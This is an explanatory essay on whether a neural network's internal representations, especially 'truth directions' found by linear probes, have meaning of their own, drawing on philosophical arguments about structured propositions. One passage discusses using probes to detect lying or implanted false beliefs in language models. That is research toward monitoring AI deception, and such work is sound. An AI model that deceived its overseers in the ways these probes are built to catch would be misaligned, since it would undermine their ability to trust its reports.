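# Do a Neural Network's Internal Representations Have Their Own Meaning, or Does an Interpreter Supply It?

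## What does it mean for a direction in a network to represent something?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts the network's internal settings until its outputs are good, but no programmer specifies what the numbers in the middle stand for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. They often report that a certain direction among the numbers encodes whether a sentence is true, and some describe that direction as a record of what the network believes. Philosophers have long argued about what makes a word, a map or a brain state stand for something else. For networks, the question is whether the facts about a network settle what its internal states mean, or whether the researcher who interprets it supplies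 the meaning.

### Activation vectors and linear probes

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, and each produces 4,096 numbers for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, took the vector at the full stop that ends each sentence, because in models of this kind the vector at the last position can depend on all the text before it.

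A probe is a small, separate model that predicts a label from activation vectors. To build one, a researcher labels a set of sentences true or false, runs them through the network, stores the vectors and fits the probe to vectors and labels together. The network itself stays as it was. A linear probe has the form

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, so that p serves as the probability that the label is "true". The vector w is the probe direction.

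Suppose that activation vectors had only two entries, that "The city of Paris is in France" produced h = (1.5, 0.5), that "The city of Baghdad is in China" produced h = (−0.5, 1.0), and that training gave w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For the Paris sentence the total is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.0, and σ(2.0) is about 0.88. For the Baghdad sentence the total is −1.0 − 1.0 − 0.5 = −2.5, which gives about 0.08. Moving the Paris vector by (1, 2), to (2.5, 2.5), leaves the total at 2.0, because movement at right angles to w never changes the probe's score, however large it is. In a real vector of 4,096 entries, there are 4,095 independent directions in which the activations can change without changing the score.

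Truth probes, which aim to separate true statements from false ones, can work well on sentences quite unlike those they were trained on. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the two larger Llama 2 models they studied, the same probes sorted true from false translations of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy. Wording alone does not explain such results. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on sentences about cities and their negations, using word patterns instead of activations. This classifier scored 0.50, which is chance, on negated translation sentences, while the published probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99. Probes can also fail badly on new kinds of sentences. A probe trained only on "larger than" sentences got 7% of "smaller than" sentences right in the 13-billion-parameter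 model and 55% in the 70-billion-parameter one.

Many researchers infer the linear representation hypothesis from results of this kind. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) states it as the claim that linear methods can recover concepts from a network's activations because the concepts are arranged there in a roughly linear way. The hypothesis is therefore about the network as well as the probe.

### Vehicles, contents and truth conditions

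The word "representation" has two meanings here. In machine learning it usually means any internal encoding of data that a model can compute with, so every activation vector is a representation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, defend this as a useful engineering term. Philosophers use the word more narrowly. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reserves it for internal items that stand for something, as the numeral "2" stands for the number two. Calling an activation vector a representation in the engineering sense doesn't settle whether it is one in this second sense.

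A representation has a vehicle, which is the item that does the representing, and a content, which is what it represents. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives the example of a map, where the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. It also points out that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both, sometimes for a neuron or direction inside the model and sometimes for the fur or whiskers in a photograph. The two need to be investigated separately, because a researcher can know exactly which direction in which layer separates two sets of sentences and still not know what that direction represents.

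Some contents are true or false and others are not. "Paris" picks out a city but makes no claim. "Paris is in France" expresses a proposition, something a person can believe or say, and its truth condition is that Paris is in France. Chalmers shows why this matters with a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, which is compatible with both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". A truth direction, if it represents anything, would presumably represent the property of being true, and a high value along it for a given sentence would represent the proposition that the sentence is true. It is far from obvious how a list of numbers could represent a proposition, and some philosophers argue that even an ordered list of the right objects, such as ⟨Paris, being in, France⟩, has no truth condition of its own.

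Saying what a state means is also different from saying why it means that. The sign "+" means addition, and it does so because of how a community uses it. A stranger could not learn its meaning from its shape. Philosophers call the first kind of statement semantic and the second metasemantic. Chalmers draws the same distinction for neurons in the visual system, where a neuron represents edges and does so because of its causal connections with edges. A theory of content answers the "why" question, and the main candidates appeal to the information a state carries, its use or its history. The sentence "this direction encodes truth" is a semantic claim. A probe's accuracy is evidence for it only given some view, usually unstated, about what makes such claims correct.

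### Three questions in one claim

"This direction encodes a belief" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Many things vary with a network's input without representing anything. The chip that runs the network may well get hotter with longer sentences, and a probe could then predict sentence length from a thermometer reading, but hardly anyone would conclude that the heat represents sentence length.

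*What does a state represent?* If a state represents something, it might represent whether a sentence is true, or some other property that correlates with truth in the sentences tested so far.

A direction that represents a proposition may not amount to a belief, because belief is only one of several attitudes a thinker can take to a proposition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) contrast believing that the house is on fire with intending to set it on fire. A network might likewise represent a sentence as true within a story it is continuing. Some systems may have contents without having beliefs in any ordinary sense. Chalmers, for example, finds it plausible that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal.

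Published claims differ in how far they go. Williams and colleagues quote an early probing paper by Azaria and Mitchell whose stated aim was to extract "the LLM's internal belief", which assumes a yes to the first question and a particular answer to the third. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) are more cautious in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using "belief" as an operational shorthand and granting that their probes may track something related, such as coherence or how likely a statement is to appear. There is also disagreement about what a state must do to count as a belief. One common requirement is that the system use the state to guide its behaviour.

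### Intrinsic or relational, privileged or chosen

The debate involves two contrasts that people often treat as one. The first is about where content comes from. Intrinsic content would belong to a thing regardless of its relations to anything else, while relational content depends on causes, effects, history or environment. The second is about rival readings, where a reading assigns contents to the states of a system. A reading is privileged if the facts support it over its rivals without anyone's stipulation, and chosen if it holds because someone picked it.

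| | Privileged | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| **Relational** | Tree rings: each ring goes with a year of growth, whether or not anyone counts them | A red traffic light: it means "stop" because people settled on that rule |
| **Intrinsic** | No everyday example that everyone accepts; some philosophers would place part of the content of thoughts here | Empty: a content that someone assigns depends on that person, so it is not intrinsic |

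The top row is the important one for networks. Nothing about a ring of wood considered in isolation makes it a sign of a year. The connection lies in how trees grow through the seasons, which is a relation, and yet a forester cannot simply decide that each ring stands for a decade. So an argument that a list of numbers has no meaning in itself does not yet show that its meaning is up to the interpreter. (The example has a limit. A tree with one ring too many has not made a mistake, and some philosophers would deny for that reason that the rings represent anything in the full sense.)

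The traffic light has derived content, meaning content that comes from the minds of people who assigned it or use the light that way. The content is "chosen" in the sense that people originally picked the signal, and green could have meant "stop" equally well. Individual drivers can't choose again, because the convention now binds them all.

Philosophers disagree about the lower left cell. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that a different chemical takes the place of water. A person here and a duplicate there could be alike inside and still mean different liquids by "water". Most philosophers concluded that content depends at least partly on surroundings. Chalmers accepts this but holds that mental states also have "narrow" content, which depends only on what happens inside the system. Even narrow content would be intrinsic to the whole system, so a single direction in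 a network might still get its content from its relations with the other parts.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Two readings can fit the evidence equally well for either of two reasons. The evidence may underdetermine the answer, which means there is a correct reading but the evidence doesn't settle which it is. If an entry in a ship's log is smudged, the captain still wrote one particular word, though readers may never recover it. Or the answer may be indeterminate, which means that all the facts together fit several readings, so none of them is the correct one. If one person sees a moth in an inkblot and another sees a mask, a complete history of the ink would not make either of them right.

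Interpretability research has clear cases in which experimental results don't determine what a feature represents. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) describes an experiment in which a feature seemed to track the opinion of a character named Alice. The results were equally compatible with a simpler hypothesis, that the feature only registered whether two words in the text, each either "positive" or "negative", matched. Testing the feature on text where the two hypotheses predict different values could in principle distinguish them.

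Indeterminacy is harder to establish, because even if two interpretations fit the current evidence equally well, new evidence might favor one of them. This is less of a problem for neural networks because, as Chalmers notes, researchers can have near-complete knowledge of the algorithmic facts about an AI system, which nobody has for a human brain. If two interpretations still fit equally well given all those facts and the facts about training and environment, more measurement would not help.

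### One direction, four readings

A probe direction from a middle layer of a language model might score high on true sentences and low on false ones, even on topics left out of the training set. At least four interpretations of what the direction represents would fit this result.

- **"True"**: a high value means that the sentence is true.
- **"False", with the sign reversed**: the direction measures falsehood, and a high value means that there is little of it.
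- **"Widely asserted"**: a high value means that most texts on the matter agree with the sentence.
- **"Would be labelled true by the annotators"**: a high value means that the people who prepared the training labels would have accepted the sentence.

Changing the sign of both w and b reverses the reading, so the probe outputs 1 − p. In the worked example, the Paris sentence now gets 0.12, its probability of being false. Researchers normally use labels to choose the sign. Without labels, the sign is ambiguous. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) compared unsupervised probes from several tasks in Llama 3.1 70B and found them highly similar, but only once differences in sign were ignored. No test sentence can distinguish "true" from "false, reversed", because the two readings sort every sentence identically. If anything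 distinguishes them, it must be what the rest of the network does with a high value.

"Widely asserted" has better support than it may first seem to. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they used simple, uncontroversial statements and so cannot distinguish truth from being "commonly believed". They do have evidence that the direction doesn't merely mark probable text. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", their largest model gave "France" the highest probability of any country, although that ending makes the sentence false, and across the negated city sentences truth and probability correlated at −0.63. This doesn't rule out "widely asserted", because an improbable sentence can still agree with what most texts imply. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe the "truth" that language models encode as consistency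 with the majority of training examples. In their small artificial model, the true answer for each subject is the one that appears frequently.

Poulis and colleagues define truth for their experiments as agreement with the gold label, the reference answer attached to each sentence, so annotators' judgments affect what counts as true. This makes no difference for the location of Paris, but it could for "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable". Marks and Tegmark list that sentence as an example that human labellers marked true, and concede that such statements can be ambiguous or have unclear truth values.

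Sentences on which the readings disagree are easy to find. Sturgeon and colleagues use the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, which physicists of Darwin's time accepted. Suppose a network was trained only on books from that period, and a probe was trained on labels from readers of that period. If the direction scored the aether sentence high, that would seem to be evidence that it represents what is widely asserted, or what the annotators judged true. But someone who favours "true" could reply that the direction does represent truth and the network is wrong about the aether, as the physicists were. A mistaken representation of truth and an accurate representation of common opinion can produce the same score. Landau and Keren describe the general problem, which they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, with the example of a horse in poor light that triggers the brain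 state normally caused by dogs. Until something settles whether that state means "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light", the case does not count as an error. Such test sentences therefore help only if we also have an account of what would make the direction's value a mistake.

### What depends on the reading

Researchers already use truth probes to find out what a model believes. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used one to measure a model's belief in false facts that researchers had implanted. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures, then used a probe to score falsehoods that those figures would have accepted, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. The scores rose by only 0.05, and they concluded that this kind of role-play changes what the model says but has little effect on what it represents as true. On the "widely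 asserted" reading, the small rise shows that the model still represents what most texts say, which it could do whether or not it had adopted the character's view.

Lie detection depends even more directly on how the probe score is interpreted, since a lie is a statement the speaker does not believe. A gap between a model's output and its probe score is evidence of lying if the score reflects the model's own view, but if the score reflects common opinion, the gap may show only that the model has departed from that opinion. Timing is also a problem. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) criticises researchers who asked a model about a secret value after the fact and took the readout as a belief it had held all along, when the readout might show only what the model favoured when asked.

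A direction that represented the annotators' verdicts would be most misleading on questions that people cannot answer for themselves, because it would repeat the annotators' errors. Its accuracy on cities and Spanish vocabulary would not reveal this problem. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* notes that supervised methods need accurate human labels even when the model surpasses human ability.

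## Why do ordered tuples have no truth conditions of their own?

An ordered tuple is a list in which order matters, so ⟨a, b⟩ and ⟨b, a⟩ are different even though they have the same members. Many philosophers have used tuples to model propositions because they wanted a proposition to have parts, as a sentence does, without belonging to any particular language. A German speaker who says "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who says "Snow is white" express the same proposition, which belongs to neither language.

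The prevailing model of the 1960s gave propositions no such parts. It identified a proposition with the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been, in which it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) explains why many philosophers abandoned this model. "Bachelors are unmarried" and "Brothers are male siblings" are both true in every possible world, so on this model they express the same proposition. The model also implies that anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 believes that there is no greatest natural number. Tuples distinguish such contents. They represent "Jason loves Patty" as ⟨loving, Jason, Patty⟩ and "Patty loves Jason" as ⟨loving, Patty, Jason⟩. David Kaplan, who helped revive this approach in the 1970s, called it "really a picture and not a theory".

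### Three rules for one tuple

It seems obvious that ⟨loving, Jason, Patty⟩ is true if Jason loves Patty. But this is a rule for reading the tuple, and other rules would work too. Pagin (2016), in *A general argument against structured propositions*, sets out the standard objection with a relation R and two objects a and b. The tuple ⟨R, a, b⟩ could be true when

- a bears R to b (Jason loves Patty);
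- b bears R to a (Patty loves Jason); or
- f(a) bears R to f(b), where f is some function (if f takes people to their mothers, Jason's mother loves Patty's mother).

The tuple ⟨R, a, b⟩ is identified by its three items and their order. These don't determine which rule is correct, since all three rules apply to the same tuple. "True" has no established meaning for tuples, and anyone who gives it one has added something to them. Pagin raises the same difficulty about belief. We could stipulate that to believe ⟨R, a, b⟩ is to believe that a bears R to b, but that would give "believe" a new sense.

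Adding the rule for reading a tuple to the tuple itself does not give it truth conditions. Bertrand Russell met the same problem in 1903 when he analysed "A differs from B". The list "A, difference, B" is not a proposition, and adding the relations that difference bears to A and to B only gave him a longer list. Similarly, ⟨R, a, b, "read from left to right"⟩ is a tuple of four items, and we need a further rule to treat the fourth item as an instruction.

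In *Why the Traditional Conceptions of Propositions can't be Correct*, a chapter of a book first published in 2014, Soames (2023) lists eight constructions out of sets and tuples for the sentence "Identity is different from difference", draws two tree diagrams, and asks which of them is the proposition. He considers the question absurd because nothing in any of them is predicated of anything, so none represents the world as being some way. His objection is not that the candidates are equally good. We could adopt rules for interpreting one of these structures, but then it would be like a sentence, which has a meaning because people gave it one, whereas a proposition was supposed to be the meaning itself.

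### Benacerraf's two schoolboys

The pattern of argument comes from the philosophy of mathematics. Benacerraf (1965), in *What Numbers Could Not Be*, imagines two boys, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before arithmetic. Their parents then tell them which sets the numbers are. Both boys start with 1 as {∅}, the set whose only member is the empty set, but they form the next number differently. Ernie takes the set containing the previous number and all of that number's members, while Johnny takes the set containing just the previous number. Their accounts of 3 are therefore

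- Ernie: {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}}
- Johnny: {{{∅}}}

Both boys can prove the ordinary laws of arithmetic and count marbles, but Ernie can prove that 3 is a member of 17, and Johnny can prove that it isn't. For Ernie, the number 17 has 17 members, while for Johnny it has one.

The number 3 cannot be two different sets, so at most one boy is right. Benacerraf then argues that if 3 were one particular set, there would have to be some reason for thinking so, and nothing people do with number words provides one. He finds it hardly tenable that 3 is a particular set but nobody could ever know which, and concludes that numbers are not sets at all.

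According to Pagin, the philosopher George Bealer made the corresponding point about tuples in 1993. We could pair a given proposition with any of several tuples, and a given tuple with any of several propositions, and Bealer saw no good reason to treat any of these pairings as an identity. Bealer's solution was to deny that propositions have parts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, each proposition is instead associated with a "decomposition tree" that shows which logical operations, applied to which objects and properties, yield it.

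### Pagin's general argument

The objection to tuples leaves open that some other structured object might do better. Pagin argues that none can:

1. A proposition has its truth condition without anyone's arbitrary choice. There must therefore be a privileged function T that takes each proposition to its truth condition.
2. If two truth conditions are equivalent by logic or by the meanings of words, they are one and the same truth condition.
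3. Structured objects are finer-grained than truth conditions, because different structured objects would have to share a truth condition.
4. So structured objects are not identical with truth conditions, and T cannot be the identity function, which takes everything to itself.
5. No other candidate for T is privileged.
6. So propositions are not structured objects.

The opening premise requires what Pagin calls having truth conditions "intrinsically". His definition rules out arbitrary choice but allows truth conditions to depend on other things. If some relation to the world favoured one mapping over its rivals, that would meet the requirement.

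Pagin represents every kind of structured object as a tree, with the whole object at the root, its immediate parts branching off from it, and their parts branching off from them. The branches may have an order. Tuples, nested sets and grammatical trees all fit this description. Pagin leaves open what the branches stand for, and one of his trees has a man called George at the root and his four sons below, although no son is a part of his father. He then grants, for the sake of argument, that a basic operation P forms a structured proposition P(R, a, b) out of R, a and b in that order. This would settle which parts the proposition has but leave open what its truth condition is.

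He puts four constraints on T. It must treat all objects of the same shape uniformly, every truth condition must be T's value for some object, that value must depend only on the object's own parts, and T should be as simple as possible. The identity function would be simplest, so he rules it out first. Loving and being loved by are different relations, so P(loving, Jason, Patty) and P(being loved by, Patty, Jason) are different objects. Yet the conditions that Jason loves Patty and that Patty is loved by Jason are equivalent, and hence the same. We can form four objects from these two relations and two people, but only two truth conditions, so T can't be the identity function.

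Pagin's main case uses six three-place relations. He leaves them abstract, but recommending someone to someone else is an example. All six objects in the table below, read in the obvious way, are true exactly when Ann recommends Ben to Cleo.

| Relation | Meaning | Object |
|---|---|---|
| R₁(x, y, z) | x recommends y to z | P(R₁, Ann, Ben, Cleo) |
| R₂(x, y, z) | x gives y a recommendation for z | P(R₂, Ann, Cleo, Ben) |
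| R₃(x, y, z) | x is someone whom y recommends to z | P(R₃, Ben, Ann, Cleo) |
| R₄(x, y, z) | x is someone for whom y gets a recommendation from z | P(R₄, Ben, Cleo, Ann) |
| R₅(x, y, z) | x gets from y a recommendation for z | P(R₅, Cleo, Ann, Ben) |
| R₆(x, y, z) | x gets a recommendation for y from z | P(R₆, Cleo, Ben, Ann) |

Each of the six relations can combine with the three people in six orders, which makes 36 structured objects. But there are only six truth conditions, one for each way of deciding who recommends whom to whom. T must therefore take several objects to the same condition, and there is more than one way to do that. For any rearrangement π of the positions 1, 2 and 3, we can define a mapping

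T_π(P(R, a₁, a₂, a₃)) = that R(a_π(1), a_π(2), a_π(3))

The object P(R₁, Ann, Ben, Cleo) has a different truth condition under each mapping π, written as the order in which it takes the three people.

| π | Truth condition of P(R₁, Ann, Ben, Cleo) |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Ann recommends Ben to Cleo |
| 1, 3, 2 | Ann recommends Cleo to Ben |
| 2, 1, 3 | Ben recommends Ann to Cleo |
| 2, 3, 1 | Ben recommends Cleo to Ann |
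| 3, 1, 2 | Cleo recommends Ann to Ben |
| 3, 2, 1 | Cleo recommends Ben to Ann |

Each of these mappings is uniform and uses only the object's own parts. Each assigns every one of the 36 objects one of six truth conditions, with exactly six objects per condition. Pagin grants that the order 1, 2, 3 feels natural but sees no mathematical reason to rank it above the others.

### What "privileged" means in the argument

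Pagin says that his idea of a privileged mapping is epistemic, meaning that a mapping is privileged if we can see a reason to rank it above its rivals. He admits that he can't rule out a ranking that nobody knows about, or even could know about, but he thinks it wouldn't matter. His conclusion is therefore weaker than it sounds, because he argues only that we have no reason to prefer one mapping, which could be true even if some fact favours one.

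The lack of a reason to prefer one reading of a tuple shows that there is no fact about which reading is correct only if we accept something like Benacerraf's principle that a correct answer must have arguments in its favour. This inference is plausible for tuples, because a tuple is fully determined by its members and their order, so further research has nothing more to uncover. The inference is much riskier for a trained network, or anything else with causes, effects and a history, because an undiscovered fact about these might favour one reading.

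### Sets of worlds can be read in reverse

Replacing ordered tuples with unstructured sets of possible worlds does not solve the problem. By the usual convention, a set Q is true at a world w when w is in Q. Pagin points out that one could also count Q as true at w when w is *not* in Q. He calls this alternative more cumbersome and less natural, "but perfectly workable". On the usual convention, the set for "it is raining and windy" contains the worlds that are in both the "raining" set and the "windy" set. On the reversed convention, the "raining" set contains the worlds without rain and the "windy" set those without wind, so the set for "raining and windy" contains every world that is in either. If we change the rules for "and", "or" and "if" to match the reversed convention, we get all the same inferences.

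Soames asks what a set containing only possible worlds 1, 2 and 3 represents. We could use it to claim that the actual world is one of the three, or equally well to claim that it isn't. Some theorists replace the set with a function that assigns "true" to worlds 1 to 3 and "false" to all others. Soames responds by replacing the two values with the North Pole and the South Pole. Nobody would think that a function from worlds to poles is a claim, and the original function seems to be one only because we already understand the words "true" and "false".

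Pagin's remaining candidate is the truth condition itself. If a proposition is a truth condition, then T is the identity function and there is no mapping to choose. This assumes that truth conditions are entities in their own right, which Pagin takes for granted but some of his opponents would not.

### Adding speakers and thinkers

The philosopher Jeffrey King also treats propositions as structured, but he brings in a language. On his 2007 account, as Pagin presents it, the proposition that Rebecca swims is the fact that, in some language, two words stand in a grammatical relation, the words mean Rebecca and swimming, and the relation encodes that Rebecca has the property of swimming. King says he cannot see how anything could represent the world "independently of minds and languages".

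Pagin has two objections to King's account. The first is that King's facts get their structure from their relation to a language, so they aren't structured objects in Pagin's sense. The second is that King's definition of truth for propositions, given in an appendix, looks like one more stipulation. The first objection does King little harm, because it puts his facts outside the scope of Pagin's argument, and King never meant them to be independent of speakers. If English grammar gives the subject of "recommends" the role of recommender, then speakers' practice settles which of the six readings is right. But King's account starts from words that already have meanings, so it can't explain how anything comes to have a meaning in the first place.

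In *Propositions as Cognitive Event Types*, Soames starts instead from thinkers, who predicate properties of objects in perception as well as in thought. The proposition that a ball is red is then the type of event in which an agent predicates redness of the ball. In every possible event of this type, someone represents the ball as red, so we can say that the type represents it as red too. The proposition is true if the ball is as those agents represent it. Peter Hanks similarly holds that propositions are types of mental or speech acts.

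In *Cognitive Propositions*, Schiffer raises a worry he credits to King. Al's act of kissing Betty doesn't itself kiss Betty, so it's unclear why an act of predicating redness should itself predicate redness. Soames replies that we say this in a derivative sense, as when we call an act intelligent without supposing that the act itself thinks quickly. Schiffer accepts this as a good explanation, but he also objects that types of act are abstract, and so no less remote from the physical world than the propositions they are meant to replace. In *Reply to Schiffer and Caplan* (2023), Soames answers that he never objected to propositions being abstract. He thinks the traditional accounts fail because they don't explain how propositions represent anything.

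Soames's own account avoids the problem of rival mappings. An agent who thinks that Ann recommends Ben to Cleo has already put Ann in the role of the recommender, so there is no order left to interpret. The account also falls outside Pagin's argument, because Pagin excludes objects that we can specify only by mentioning what their parts represent. But Soames takes for granted that the agent is predicating redness and not some other property. As Schiffer notes, he doesn't define what it is to predicate a property or to pick out an object in thought. A theory of content must still explain what makes an agent represent one thing and not another.

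### Tuples as models

Perhaps nobody needs to say that propositions *are* tuples. In *Singular concepts*, Salmón (2024) develops a system from the logician Alonzo Church in which tuples act as "surrogates" for propositions, and he says that these surrogates are not propositions. Schiffer says that ⟨Fido, doghood⟩ represents the proposition that Fido is a dog. If the tuple were the proposition, we would have to decide whether ⟨doghood, Fido⟩ was a better candidate.

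This is a good defence of propositions, but it implies that tuples have no truth conditions of their own. Someone has to say which features of a model correspond to what, and judge whether the correspondence is right. Salmón's own revision of Church's system is an example. Suppose that every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa. Church's system then gives "Socrates has a heart" and "Socrates has a kidney" the same surrogate. Salmón knows from what the sentences mean that they express different propositions, so he corrects the tuples to fit.

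Schiffer has two further arguments. The first is that propositions have their truth conditions essentially, and that this needs no more explanation than the fact that sets have members. Soames thinks a theory of propositions does have to explain it. The second argument is about the tuples themselves. A pair such as ⟨⟨Ava, Bob⟩, loving⟩ determines, without any interpreter, the condition that Ava loves Bob, which Schiffer calls its T-condition, and the condition that Ava doesn't love Bob, which he calls its F-condition. T-conditions stand in logical relations to one another just as propositions do, so the pairs seem suited to be the things we believe. But each pair determines both conditions equally, along with the condition that Bob loves Ava. According to the objection, someone has to pick one of these as the truth condition, and Schiffer does so when he calls one the "T-condition".

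### Is one order simply more natural?

Some philosophers reject Benacerraf's claim that the two boys are tied. Avron and Grabmayr (2023), in *Breaking the Tie*, argue from mathematical practice that Ernie's sets, the von Neumann ordinals, are better than the alternatives. Steinhart agrees in *Why Numbers are Sets* and lists the standard reasons, one of which is that each number is then the set of all smaller numbers (counting from 0). If they are right, reasons that mathematicians recognise can break a tie that looks perfect to philosophers.

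A defender of tuples could try the same strategy. Among the six mappings, the order 1, 2, 3 is special in at least one way, because it is the only one that leaves every item in its place. This reply is stronger than Pagin allows. He treats his six relations as distinct because the order of their places matters. If relations do have a first, second and third place of their own, only one mapping matches those places to the positions in the object. It is still unclear why that match should determine when the tuple is true. The only reason may be our habit of writing things in the order in which we mean them, whereas the case for Ernie's sets appeals to mathematical advantages. The reply succeeds only if naturalness can make a reading correct, which many philosophers would dispute.

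### Rejecting the equivalence premise

The weakest part of Pagin's argument is probably the premise that equivalent truth conditions are identical. Salmón favours a strict standard, which he takes from Church, on which even "Romeo loves Juliet" and "Juliet is loved by Romeo" differ in content. He also repeats an argument that Church gave in lectures in 1977 against treating logically equivalent propositions as identical:

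- Suppose that p logically entails q. Then p is equivalent to "p and q".
- If equivalent propositions are identical, anyone who believes p also believes "p and q".
- Anyone who believes "p and q" believes q.
- So everyone already believes every logical consequence of each of their beliefs, and a proof could never bring anyone to believe something new.

Pagin can avoid this result, since his premise is about truth conditions and he accepts that an account of belief sentences also needs structured meanings, though he doesn't count those meanings as propositions. But if, like Salmón, we want one thing to be both what we believe and what is true or false, we have good reason to reject the premise.

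Suppose, then, that truth conditions are as fine-grained as structured objects. The recommendation example would have 36 truth conditions, as many as there are objects, so counting could no longer show that the objects and the conditions are different things, and Pagin's general argument would fail. The original objection to tuples would still hold, because it doesn't rely on counting. There would still be six uniform ways to pair the objects with the conditions, and someone could read the ordered list ⟨R₁, Ann, Ben, Cleo⟩ in any of those ways.

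### What survives

The objection to tuples is therefore more secure than Pagin's generalisation of it. If we treat a tuple or a set of worlds as only a mathematical object, its members and their arrangement do not give it one truth condition rather than another, unless naturalness alone is enough to determine which it has. King, Soames and the defenders of models all accept this in practice, since each adds something to the structure or looks for the proposition elsewhere.

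It doesn't follow that each interpreter can choose the reading, any more than each driver can decide what a red traffic light means.

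## Are trained networks different because nobody stipulates their states?

An activation vector is an ordered list of numbers, so it is a tuple. If ⟨loving, Jason, Patty⟩ has no truth condition of its own, ⟨0.31, −1.20, 0.07, …⟩ seems even less likely to have one, since it doesn't contain the people it would have to be about. But philosophers make up their tuples and can adopt any rule for reading them, whereas nobody makes up the activation vectors of a trained network. The tuple argument applies to networks only if nothing besides the numbers in a vector could favour one reading of it.

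### Different numbers, same behaviour

The best reason to think the argument carries over is that a network's internal numbers can change completely while its behaviour stays the same. Suppose a small network produces the vector (1, 0) for "Paris is in France" and (0, 1) for "Baghdad is in China". The next layer multiplies each vector's entries by the weights (1, −1) and adds the results. The network prints "true" if the sum is positive and "false" if it is negative.

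An engineer could rotate every activation vector a quarter turn anticlockwise, which changes (x, y) to (−y, x), and rotate the next layer's weights the same way.

| | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for "Paris is in France" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Vector for "Baghdad is in China" | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Weights of the next layer | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Total for the Paris sentence | 1 | 1 |
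| Total for the Baghdad sentence | −1 | −1 |

Both networks print the same word for the same sentence, but the vector (0, 1) goes with the false sentence in the original network and the true one in the rotated network. So the vector can't mean "true" or "false" by itself.

The same thing works at any size. If one layer computes h = Ux from its input x, and the next computes Vh, an engineer can pick any rotation matrix R, replace U with RU, and replace V with VRᵀ, where Rᵀ is the rotation that undoes R. The result is

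(VRᵀ)(RU)x = V(RᵀR)Ux = VUx

because RᵀR leaves every vector as it was. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, the layers read from and add to a running total called the residual stream. They do this through weights of this kind, so an engineer can rotate the whole stream, with some adjustment for the steps that rescale each vector. This doesn't work everywhere in a network. Many layers contain a step that acts on each entry separately, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. That step would turn the rotated Baghdad vector (−1, 0) into (0, 0) and lose the information. At such a point an engineer can still reorder the entries, if the weights change to match, so even there the position of a number in the list has no meaning of its own.

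The two networks resemble Benacerraf's two schoolboys, who use different sets for the number 3 but agree about all the arithmetic. Besides giving the same outputs, the networks have the same distances and angles between their vectors. The same sentences produce corresponding vectors, and a probe trained on the rotated network would find a rotated direction and give identical scores. The rotation therefore counts against the idea that the numbers carry content by themselves, but it doesn't supply two rival readings of one network. If the engineer had rotated the vectors without changing the next layer, the Paris sentence would have scored 0 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −1, and the network would have printed "false".

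### Storing order in a vector

A vector can also encode an ordered tuple, which makes the comparison with the philosophers' tuples much closer. Simply adding a vector for Jason to a vector for Patty won't do it, because the sum is the same in either order. A method that goes back to Paul Smolensky's work of 1990, the tensor product representation, solves this problem. As Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, define it, each item (the "filler") gets one vector and each position (the "role") gets another, and the whole structure is

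T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Here f ⊗ r is the matrix we get by multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r. Let the fillers be a = (1, 0) for Jason and b = (0, 1) for Patty, and let the roles use the same two vectors, r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 1). Then a ⊗ r₁ has a single 1 in its top left corner, and b ⊗ r₂ has a single 1 in its bottom right corner. Adding them gives the identity matrix. Exchanging the fillers gives the swapped matrix, which has its 1s in the top right and bottom left corners.

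| Tuple | Sum | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨Jason, Patty⟩ | a ⊗ r₁ + b ⊗ r₂ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| ⟨Patty, Jason⟩ | b ⊗ r₁ + a ⊗ r₂ | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

We find out who has the first role by multiplying the matrix by r₁, which picks out its first column. This gives (1, 0), or Jason, for the identity matrix and (0, 1), or Patty, for the swapped one. A network could hold either matrix as an activation vector with four entries, so it can store order.

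The matrix still doesn't determine who loves whom. If the part of the network that answers "Who is in love?" multiplies by r₁, the first role is the lover's, and the identity matrix produces the answer "Jason". In a network where that part multiplies by r₂, the same matrix produces "Patty". These are two of the rival mappings from the standard objection to tuples. In a network, though, the multiplication is a physical process that already uses either r₁ or r₂, so nobody has to adopt a rule for it.

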